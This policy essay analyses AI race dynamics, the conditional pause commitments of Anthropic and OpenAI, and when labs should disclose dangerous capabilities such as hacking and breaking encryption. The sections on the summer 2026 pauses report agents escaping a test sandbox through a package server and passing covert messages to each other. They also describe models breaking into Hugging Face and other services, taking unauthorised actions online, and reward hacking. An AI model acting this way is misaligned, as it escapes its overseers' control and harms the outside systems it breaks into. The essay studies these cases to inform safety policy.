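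Chinese competition matters most under the rule modelled on OpenAI's clause. When the American leader first reaches the capability, nobody else has released it, so the clause doesn't let the leader lower its safeguards. Six months later, the Chinese follower could release an open-weight model with weak safeguards, and both American companies could then consider lowering theirs to just above the follower's level. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's long simulated attacks about four months after Mythos 5 came out. With gaps that short, OpenAI could have to decide whether to lower its safeguards soon after each new danger appears. That decision would depend mostly on the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, and OpenAI itself would judge whether the condition was met.

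A single rule that covered both American companies would let them use their six-month lead over China together.

### The case for conditions and the case against

Anthropic argues in its defence that pausing alone can make the world less safe. If a careful company stops while others go on, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company loses its chance to do useful safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI makes a similar case for shared thresholds, at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that a company holding back alone can lose ground.

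In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley put rough numbers on the defence. If a company thinks powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it first, but a 60% chance if anyone else does, stopping alone looks like a bad bet.

The comment leaves out the harm that the company does by racing. Let p be the company's chance of finishing first if it races, and let x be the number of percentage points by which its racing lowers everyone's chance of success. The overall chance of a good outcome is then

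60 + 20p − x

compared with 60 if the company stops. Racing is better only if x is less than 20p. For a company with a one-in-three chance of finishing first, that means less than about seven points. The bet therefore depends on how much the company's own speed makes its rivals hurry, a figure nobody has measured.

Mowshowitz thinks this effect is serious. He argues that Anthropic's push for superintelligence leads others to race too, and that the safety standards it hopes others will copy are still far too low. He also points out that a company does not have to be first to set a good example. Amodei (2026) grants this in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but believes the leading company has more influence.

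The most damaging criticism of the new policy is that its promise lapses under competition, when it matters most. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger is greatest when the teams are nearly level, but the lead rule requires nothing in that situation. A company that is far ahead loses little by being cautious and might have waited without the rule.

The old promise was also weak because Anthropic could rewrite it, and the company did so in 2026, before the situation it feared arose. Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for about a year, argues that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work, and he welcomes the new risk reports and outside reviews. A company may do more good by keeping a modest promise than by making a strict one and dropping it under pressure. But Anthropic could have added the reports without giving up the promise to pause.

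Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. OpenAI has also said that companies acting alone should not set the rules, arguing in June that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules, safeguards, and accountability mechanisms" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

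The defence of such rules is convincing when the nearest rival is much less careful than the company that pauses, but weak when the two are about equally careful, because the company that takes the lead would then be no worse. Under its rule, Anthropic treats these cases differently only if it has strong evidence that all its close rivals are safe. A rule that required Anthropic to wait unless it had evidence of a careless rival would fit its argument better.

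Conditional promises could also work well if companies could check on each other. In June, Anthropic supported a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop on the same terms, Fortune (2026) reported. This condition covers foreign developers in a way that its written policy does not. But The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out that such a pause would need a way to confirm that rivals had stopped, agreed limits on speed, and a body with authority to call a halt, none of which existed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's statement was "a genuine call to slow down".

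### What Amodei added in November

Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on November 30, 2026, describes several steps that go beyond Anthropic's written rules:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend.
- After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research that makes later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this waiting period as experimental.
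- It has paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
- It is moving more than 100 employees to safety work, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.
- It has begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei promised in September.

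Anthropic's six-week training delay is good evidence that a company can pause without a large lead. Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have claimed a significant lead over all of them. He also said that no safety incident had forced the decision. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12% to 23% of the six to 12 months by which he estimates American companies lead Chinese ones. By delaying, Anthropic therefore risked losing much of any lead it had over its American rivals.

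It is harder to tell how much the delay slowed Anthropic. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone else replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could answer the question if Anthropic lets them publish what they see.

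The 14-day wait is a minor restriction. Anthropic's charts showed three new internal models between August and November. If all three had counted as advancing the frontier, the rule would have kept new models out of this research for six weeks in total, while researchers continued with older ones. But unlike the lead rule, the wait still applies when a competitor is close.

None of these steps has the standing of the written policy. Amodei calls them first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". Anthropic can change the Responsible Scaling Policy only with its board's approval, after consulting the Trust, and must publish the changes. It has announced no such procedure for dropping the 14-day wait.

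Amodei's proposals for legislation go further than his company's own commitments. They include "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety and security, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Such a law would cover every American frontier developer, so a close American rival would no longer be a reason to continue. It would not bind Chinese companies, and Amodei still rejects a general halt, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He makes one exception, regardless of what rivals do. He believes AI can be built safely, but writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He does not say what evidence would change his mind.

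## What developers did when their models looked dangerous

Several decisions since early 2025 test the claim that competition with China rules out caution. Anthropic kept a model from the public in the spring of 2026, and that summer OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training. In both cases an American rival was close behind and the best Chinese models trailed by several months. The clearest evidence that a company hurried because of a Chinese rival is from January 2025, and that rush probably saved only days.

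### The response to DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. The model worried investors, because of its low price, more than it worried safety researchers, but the episode shows how American companies responded when a Chinese developer suddenly came close. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 "impressive" and the competition "invigorating". He promised to speed up some releases, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI’s Altman Promises ‘Much Better’ Models After DeepSeek Reveal*. On January 31, OpenAI released a small reasoning model, o3-mini. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) cites a Wired report that OpenAI released it earlier than planned because of R1.

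OpenAI cannot have brought o3-mini's release forward by much. The company had said in December that the model could be out by the end of January (BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*). On January 17, three days before R1 was released, Altman thanked the outside researchers who had tested o3-mini for safety and said that it would ship in "~a couple of weeks" (Windows Central's *OpenAI will launch o3 mini in a couple of weeks* (2025)). It shipped exactly two weeks later. Since the outside tests were already over, R1 could have shortened only the final preparations. Altman's promise is decent evidence that a Chinese rival made OpenAI want to go faster, but o3-mini is not an example of a company skipping safety tests to keep up.

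Anthropic's Dario Amodei used the moment to argue for tighter export controls on chips. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, he agreed with opponents of AI safety laws that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, so he wanted to hold China back instead. He suggested that with a two-year lead, American developers could perhaps spend six months making their own systems safe. At the same ratio, their 2026 lead of four to seven months would allow one to two months of safety work. He also told people who wanted a pause that their "number one task" was to produce compelling evidence of danger. Some such evidence came about 18 months later, from models built by Anthropic and OpenAI.

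OpenAI also cited Chinese competition as one reason to withhold model weights. Before it released open-weight models in 2025, it had said that Chinese firms would use its technology to improve their own, according to Fortune (2025).

### Mythos Preview and how fast rivals matched it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to offer the model to the general public. In a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times. AISI also found a step up from earlier models in its own tests, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s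 cyber capabilities*.

Anthropic said it held the model back because it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first (Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026)). By June 2, these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations to join (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). This number overstates how much safer the partners became, because finding a flaw is easier than getting everyone to install the repair. Still, Anthropic could use its lead this way without slowing its own research. It also kept some of the revenue, since partners would pay for the model once they had used up $100 million in free credits.

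On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a restricted group and Fable 5, which has safeguards against hacking, to the public. US government concern about foreign access then kept the models off the market. The government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, Martin reports, and on June 23 officials were still debating how to release both models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

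OpenAI, Anthropic's nearest rival, matched Mythos Preview in about three weeks. AISI reported on April 30 that GPT-5.5 had solved 71.4% of its hardest short hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that sceptics took such results as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Equal scores could just as well mean that both models were dangerous. Either way, with a rival this close, Anthropic could not decide by itself how long this level of skill stayed scarce.

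Chinese developers took longer, although reports of a Chinese equal circulated early. One Chinese cybersecurity firm claimed to be finding flaws on nearly the scale of Mythos (OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*). Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, then reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, but that claim rested on narrow tests. CAISI ran a wider set of tests a week later and found GLM-5.2 well below Mythos. UK AISI and CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got further in July, completing a 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models completed it in six or seven.

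According to AISI, the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 at hacking was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October and made available for download in November. Mythos 5 is slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so a Chinese model had matched Preview within about six months of its announcement, and anyone could download a model that capable after about seven. This was several months sooner than scaling01's forecast of March 2027, though that forecast covered general ability, not just hacking.

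### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI stopped part of its work in July 2026 because its agents had attacked other companies. The agents were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards and should have had no internet access. They reached the internet through a server that fetches software packages, used that server to post messages to each other, and broke into Hugging Face and four other services. Most of the agents were looking for a way to pass the test. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

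OpenAI could have stopped sooner. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On July 4, the agents overloaded the server and it went down. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the hacking tests, and by July 10 the agents were collecting passwords for Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the outage did not know the message board existed. By this account, OpenAI carried on because the people in charge did not understand what was happening. There is no evidence that fear of falling behind made them less curious, though it may have.

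OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI first stopped its strongest models from running code or using tools with internet access in its research clusters, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for completing tasks. When OpenAI published the post, the largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI said it acted because of both the incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking.

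The new safeguards could slow OpenAI more than the two weeks did. The company estimates that monitoring an activity takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity itself. If OpenAI monitored all of its research computing, its research would be about 8% slower according to the formula Tadepalli uses for research speed, a loss of roughly four weeks a year. The actual slowdown is smaller because OpenAI monitors only part of this work.

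After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It reported on July 30 that Claude models had got into real computer systems in three incidents, through a test environment that an outside company had wrongly left connected to the internet. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. AISI reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic paused its hacking tests and, for several weeks, the reinforcement learning tasks it considered riskiest. By August 31 most of this training had resumed, with new software that can block an escape attempt as it happens.

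Anthropic also disclosed some earlier stops in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February, it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to win rewards without doing the tasks properly. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because its staff were producing new ones faster than anyone could check them. More than 10% turned out to have problems. The same month, it began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

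These earlier steps are among the best evidence that a company will accept some delay when a rival is close. In April, GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos Preview, and there was no public scandal to respond to. But the freeze covered changes to the tasks, and Anthropic does not claim to have stopped training that month. The backlog of unchecked tasks also suggests that the company had been going too fast before.

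The Chinese developer Zhipu also held back a model that summer. It announced on August 14 that it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got it first, much as in Anthropic's project. In Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at turning flaws into working attacks. Zhipu waited even though it was a follower with an obvious commercial reason to publish. The sacrifice was small, though, because Zhipu kept working on its models and had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws.

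OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Zhipu's announcement on August 17 and warned that open-weight models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape" (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). The next day OpenAI announced that its largest training run was still on hold, so the strong Chinese release had not led it to restart the run.

### Releases after the call for pacing

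Developers kept releasing new models at about the same rate after Amodei and others called for slower development in September. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 around the start of that month, about 12 weeks after Fable 5, and it released Fable 5.2 about ten weeks later, on November 9. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI had tightened its safeguards on August 7, when it decided that GPT-6 Astra might be critically good at hacking, and it began selling the model within eight weeks. In China, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro about three months after Kimi K3.

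But release dates are a poor measure of the pace of research. Companies finish most of a model's training well before they release it, and a new version number can mean a large improvement or a small one. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that Fable 5.1 had probably finished training a while before its release, so holding it back would have made little sense unless testers found something new. If the August pauses slowed research, the effect would appear in models released months later. The first announced break in releases came with Amodei's essay of November 30.

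The dates do rule out one reading of the September promises, that either company would immediately stop selling better models.

### What drove the decisions

The table compares the four main decisions to hold something back. The distances to rivals refer to hacking ability, the danger in each case.

| Decision | How long | Nearest rival at home | Nearest rival abroad | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
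| Anthropic keeps Mythos Preview from the public (April) | Nine weeks until Fable 5 | OpenAI, about three weeks behind | Moonshot, about six months behind | Safeguards not ready |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning (summer) | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Anthropic, roughly level | Chinese developers, four to seven months behind | Security, monitoring and alignment too weak |
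| Anthropic pauses its riskiest training tasks (August) | Several weeks | OpenAI, roughly level | Chinese developers, four to seven months behind | Monitoring and isolation too weak |
| Zhipu delays the weights of GLM-5.3 (August) | Two weeks | Moonshot, which had released K3 a month earlier | OpenAI and Anthropic, ahead on one of two tests | More safety testing needed |

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused despite having a close rival at home, so fear of rivals is not enough by itself to prevent a pause. They limited the loss by stopping only part of their work, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* noted that "neither is stopping".

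The lead over China could have made these decisions easier, but we can't tell from these cases whether it did. Chinese developers were four to seven months behind in hacking in all three American cases, so we can't compare pauses under long and short leads. The gap had shrunk since 2025 while the companies became more cautious, which counts against a simple rule that a smaller lead means less care. However, models also became much more dangerous over that period, which may explain the added caution.

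The incidents are the best explanation for the summer pauses. Both companies stopped the activities that had gone wrong, such as hacking tests and training with access to tools, and restarted them as fixes became ready. OpenAI began shutting down its hacking tests on July 19, two days before it told the public that its models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. If it had mainly wanted to reassure the public, it would have had little reason to start before the public knew.

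Public alarm may have made the pauses longer or made the companies more willing to discuss them. After the attack, there were calls for a federal investigation and an AI "kill switch", according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that some people in the industry credited the employees' open letter on pacing. Neither the calls nor the letter could have influenced Anthropic's decisions in February and April, which it kept quiet about until August.

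The planned share sales are harder to assess, because they give a company reasons both to pause and to hurry. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars each. Another break-in, or a long delay that sent customers to a competitor, could have ruined a listing. Nolan describes the two companies as competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave. That competition is a plausible reason for publishing detailed posts, but it is less likely to explain why three days of training were thrown away in private.

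Rivalry between the two companies also spread some caution. Players in the laboratory race tended to copy an opponent's unsafe moves, but Anthropic responded to OpenAI's disclosure by searching its own records and publishing what it found. Anthropic probably did not copy OpenAI's training pause, because its own pause had already lasted several weeks by August 31 and OpenAI had announced its pause only on August 18.

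American companies mentioned China mainly when they wanted something from the US government. Amodei cited it in 2025 to argue for export controls. In April 2026 Anthropic named China among the states behind existing cyberattacks, and wrote that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead". But it did not cite China as a reason to release Mythos Preview sooner. When the companies explained their pauses in August, neither mentioned China. OpenAI did warn that other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon have similar abilities, and concluded that defences had to improve.

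That silence is only weak evidence that China played no part. A company that cut a pause short because of Moonshot would be unlikely to say so, and no outsider knows how long OpenAI would have stopped without competitors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but complained of "ad hoc decisions to slow down" and said that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. A few weeks are enough to rebuild a test environment, but finding out why a model tries to break out of one could take much longer. A six-month pause for that purpose, which no developer has yet tried, would use up most or all of the American lead in hacking.

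## What a leader gains and loses by disclosing dangerous capabilities

A developer that finds a dangerous capability has to decide whether to stop work and whom to tell. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly described their models' 2026 break-ins in detail, but were much more guarded about weaknesses their models helped find in the encryption that protects the internet. The right choice depends on what each audience could do with the information and how soon rivals would have discovered it themselves.

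### What a leader can lose

A disclosure can give away a method. In 2020 OpenAI published the design, data and training method of GPT-3, and in 2022 Google published detailed measurements of how computing power, data and model design affect capability. Any competitor with enough chips could use what the two companies published. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, cites both as examples of openness that American companies have since abandoned. A warning about a dangerous capability can leave out such details. AISI's hacking scores, for example, show how good a model is at hacking without explaining how to train one.

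A disclosure can show rivals that something is possible even if it doesn't reveal the method. Suppose it would cost a follower $1 million to look for a way to break some kind of encryption, and success would be worth $10 million. If the follower thinks it has a 5% chance of success, the expected return is only $500,000, so it doesn't try. If it hears that the leader has succeeded, it might raise its estimate to 50%. The expected return is then $5 million, and the follower starts work. DeepSeek's R1 is probably an example, since OpenAI had kept the method behind its own reasoning model private.

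Disclosure can also help attackers if the vulnerable system is in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a common cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them helped cryptographers and gave criminals nothing to exploit. Mythos Preview, however, found flaws in operating systems, and it would have been reckless to publish those before anyone had repaired them.

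Finally, disclosure can bring regulation or alarm a rival state. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the break-ins by AI models led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs. A company may count such curbs as a loss, but the public may want disclosure because it can lead to them. If a foreign government learned that an American company might soon be able to read its military messages, it could speed up its own AI programme or try to sabotage the American one. This risk is a reason to be careful about announcing a decisive advantage, but a much weaker reason to hide a model's tendency to escape control, which threatens both countries.

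### What a leader can gain

Defenders can use a warning to prepare. On August 27, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to get ready for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. A general warning like this reveals almost nothing sensitive, but a hospital can't use it to work out which program to repair. A few days later, OpenAI combined a public warning with restricted access by announcing Astra's "Critical" rating and limiting the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

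Governments need information they cannot get from released models. The full report by the Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, gives an example. Anthropic's tests suggested that AI capabilities had begun improving faster with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no speed-up as of August 2026. An official deciding whether to slow AI research would want to know which was right, and test results from unreleased models could help settle it.

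After a leader discloses a dangerous capability, rivals can check their own models for the same danger, as Anthropic did when it searched its records after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The two companies had already tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025 to find problems that each company's own tests may have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Disclosure helps a competitor, but the leader benefits too if an accident at the competitor would harm everyone.

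Disclosure can also make a pause believable, because a firm that hides its newest AI systems could secretly move faster than agreed, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### Why a longer lead favours private warnings

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how the balance changes with the lead. Suppose a leader finds a way to attack a widely used system, and attackers would discover the method on their own after a time equal to the lead. If the leader publishes everything, attackers can use the method after three months. Defenders start repairs when they hear of the danger or when attacks begin. The table shows how many months attackers could exploit unrepaired systems.

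| Lead | Time to repair | Leader tells nobody | Leader warns defenders privately | Leader publishes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months | 4 months | None | 1 month |
| 12 months | 4 months | 4 months | None | 1 month |
| 6 months | 24 months | 24 months | 18 months | 21 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 24 months | 12 months | 21 months |

If the leader says nothing, systems stay exposed longest in every case, although attacks start later. When repairs are quick, publishing everything is nearly as good as a private warning. When repairs are slow, keeping the method private spares defenders nine months of exposure if the leader is 12 months ahead and three months if it is six months ahead. This assumes that the private warning reaches every defender and doesn't leak. Anthropic could plausibly reach the few companies that maintain the main browsers, but nobody can privately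 brief everyone who uses encryption.

A leader gives up little by telling an American competitor two weeks behind about a danger, because that competitor would soon discover most of what it learned anyway. A full account of the method could save a Chinese competitor six months behind up to six months. A close rival is also the one whose trust matters most for a joint pause. A leader that fears losing ground therefore risks the least by telling its nearest competitor about a danger, even though that is usually the competitor it most wants to beat.

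The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expects more openness to be mostly good in the short term. As very advanced AI approaches, however, openness about code and science, and possibly about capabilities, could make the race between developers closer. A developer might then be unable to win if it took any safety measure that slowed its work or reduced its system's performance. Openness about safety techniques and goals seems good in both the short and the long term. Bostrom adds that whether openness is good overall may depend on whose interests count. People alive today might gain from faster progress, while someone who cares equally about future generations would give more weight to avoiding a catastrophe.

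Deciding whether to disclose is hardest for capabilities, because a report that a model can break encryption is both a safety warning and news of a breakthrough. Bostrom's worry that helping competitors catch up will reduce caution also depends on leaders using their leads for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in 2026 when their models were roughly equal at hacking, so losing a lead doesn't always end caution.

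### Whether rivals should know how close they are

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing everyone's capabilities usually made the race in their model more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies the same question with a more general model. Several competitors race to use a powerful technology, each trading safety for performance, and a disaster would harm all of them. The model allows races to be more or less decisive, depending on how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues studied the most decisive kind of race, in which the highest score always wins.

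Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which competitors know nobody's capabilities, including their own, know only their own, or know everyone's. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. When capabilities are revealed, competitors that discover they are close race harder and sacrifice more safety, while those that discover a wide gap relax, because the leader has less need to hurry and the follower has less to gain by it. The benefit of discovering a wide gap can outweigh the danger of discovering a narrow one, so openness can make a race safer overall.

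The effect also depends on how much each side fears losing control. In the winner-takes-all game by Roussel and colleagues, suppose two states believe they are level and then learn that one is ahead by 0.3. If losing control is five times as bad as winning safely is good, both then pause, whereas before they might both have raced. If it is only twice as bad, they can no longer both pause because the follower races, though this is still much safer than both racing.

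A company can't get the calming effect by disclosing only when it is far ahead, because its rivals would soon learn to take silence to mean a close race and would hurry. Reporting on a fixed schedule avoids this, but the company will sometimes have to announce a near tie. American developers are often weeks or a few months apart, so near ties would be common among them, and the calming effect would be more likely between the United States and China.

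### A failed test that stops everyone

One proposal would make disclosure to rivals trigger a joint pause. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out a scheme in five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
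3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same.
4. The first developer isolates the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume work only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme could be voluntary and rely on public pressure, or developers could sign an agreement. A single auditor could also test every developer's models and tell the other developers when a model fails, or a law could require both the tests and the pauses.

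The main advantage of a joint pause by American companies is that one of them can disclose a dangerous capability without falling behind the others. Suppose a leader is two weeks ahead of an American rival and six months ahead of a Chinese one. If it pauses development alone for three months, it ends up about 11 weeks behind the American rival. If both American companies pause, it keeps its two-week lead. The Chinese company gains three months on them if it doesn't pause, but both remain ahead of it.

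The scheme is harder to run than it sounds. A rival can't tell whether its own model is similar to the one that failed without knowing something about that model's size, design or training data, which companies guard closely. The voluntary version also needs public notices to create pressure, and developers outside the scheme would learn from them that the capability is within reach. An auditor could keep the notices private and might also ease the problem of antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors.

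Alaga and Schuett say that members should not release the weights of frontier models, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. Moonshot and Zhipu, which release theirs, would have to change how they do business before they could join. Companies could also avoid failing tests by running fewer of them, so Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting employees who report skipped tests. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause after finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but few liked the idea of companies inspecting each other.

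### The encryption weaknesses of 2026

Something like a coordinated pause may have happened in 2026, with the US government acting as the auditor. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The NSA both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The talks began in the summer, and the administration asked the companies to pause this work.

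*The New York Times* reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the request came weeks earlier. The NSA pushed back on December 8, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), but *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that it did not say whether it had asked for a pause. The request probably happened, since two news organisations reported it, but VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. Outsiders, including Chinese developers, therefore cannot know whether the pause was real.

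The public learned about the weaknesses in a confusing order. On November 30, Anthropic published a different finding, a theoretical attack on some of the new "post-quantum" encryption, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. The attack would require quantum computers far more powerful than anyone can build. On December 2, the NSA urged operators of sensitive government systems to switch to post-quantum encryption immediately, citing private disclosures about encryption already in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agency told these operators to find and remove several older methods. The same day, the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* assured the public that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

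| Audience | What it learned by early December | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| US government | The companies' private reports of the weaknesses | Warn operators and ask for a pause |
| Some technology companies | A confidential briefing | Start replacing old encryption and urge customers to do the same |
| The public | That some encryption in use has weaknesses, but not which or how bad | Replace old encryption faster, or panic |
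| Foreign developers | The same as the public | Look for the weaknesses themselves |

The limits on disclosure were hard to maintain. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had received a briefing. He told people to assume that the danger covered "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Neither the government nor the AI companies had named RSA or elliptic curve cryptography, the two main families of older public-key encryption. Prince's advice helped defenders decide what to replace, but it also gave a foreign developer a better idea of where to look.

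Vagueness also caused alarm. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes increasingly dire speculation that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from becoming vulnerable. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies rose. A US official told people not to hoard food.

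Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) tried to calm these fears with a joint statement on December 5. While testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current encryption. They had promptly told the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". The weaknesses did not affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They announced no pause, but they promised to move their own systems to the new encryption by the first half of 2027, which meant bringing forward several years' work. That expensive step is the strongest evidence in the statement that they take the danger seriously.

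By the previous calculation, it was sensible to divide the information this way. Replacing encryption takes years and involves nearly everyone, so a private warning to a few companies would not have been enough. Publishing the method would have helped attackers without changing the advice to defenders, which is to switch to the new standards. The public warning could perhaps have come sooner. If the companies had their first results by July and Chinese developers were four to seven months behind in this skill as well, they could find the same weaknesses between November 2026 and February 2027, before even OpenAI and Anthropic had finished replacing their own encryption. An enemy can also record encrypted messages now and read them later, so each month of delay permanently exposes more secrets.

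Competition with China gave reasons both to pause the research and to continue it. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the research. The companies argued that "American labs are not the only research labs". Both arguments are plausible, but they apply to different kinds of work. Theft is the bigger worry if American companies are about to turn a weakness into a working attack that nobody else has. If foreign developers are close to finding the weakness anyway, pausing gives defenders less warning.

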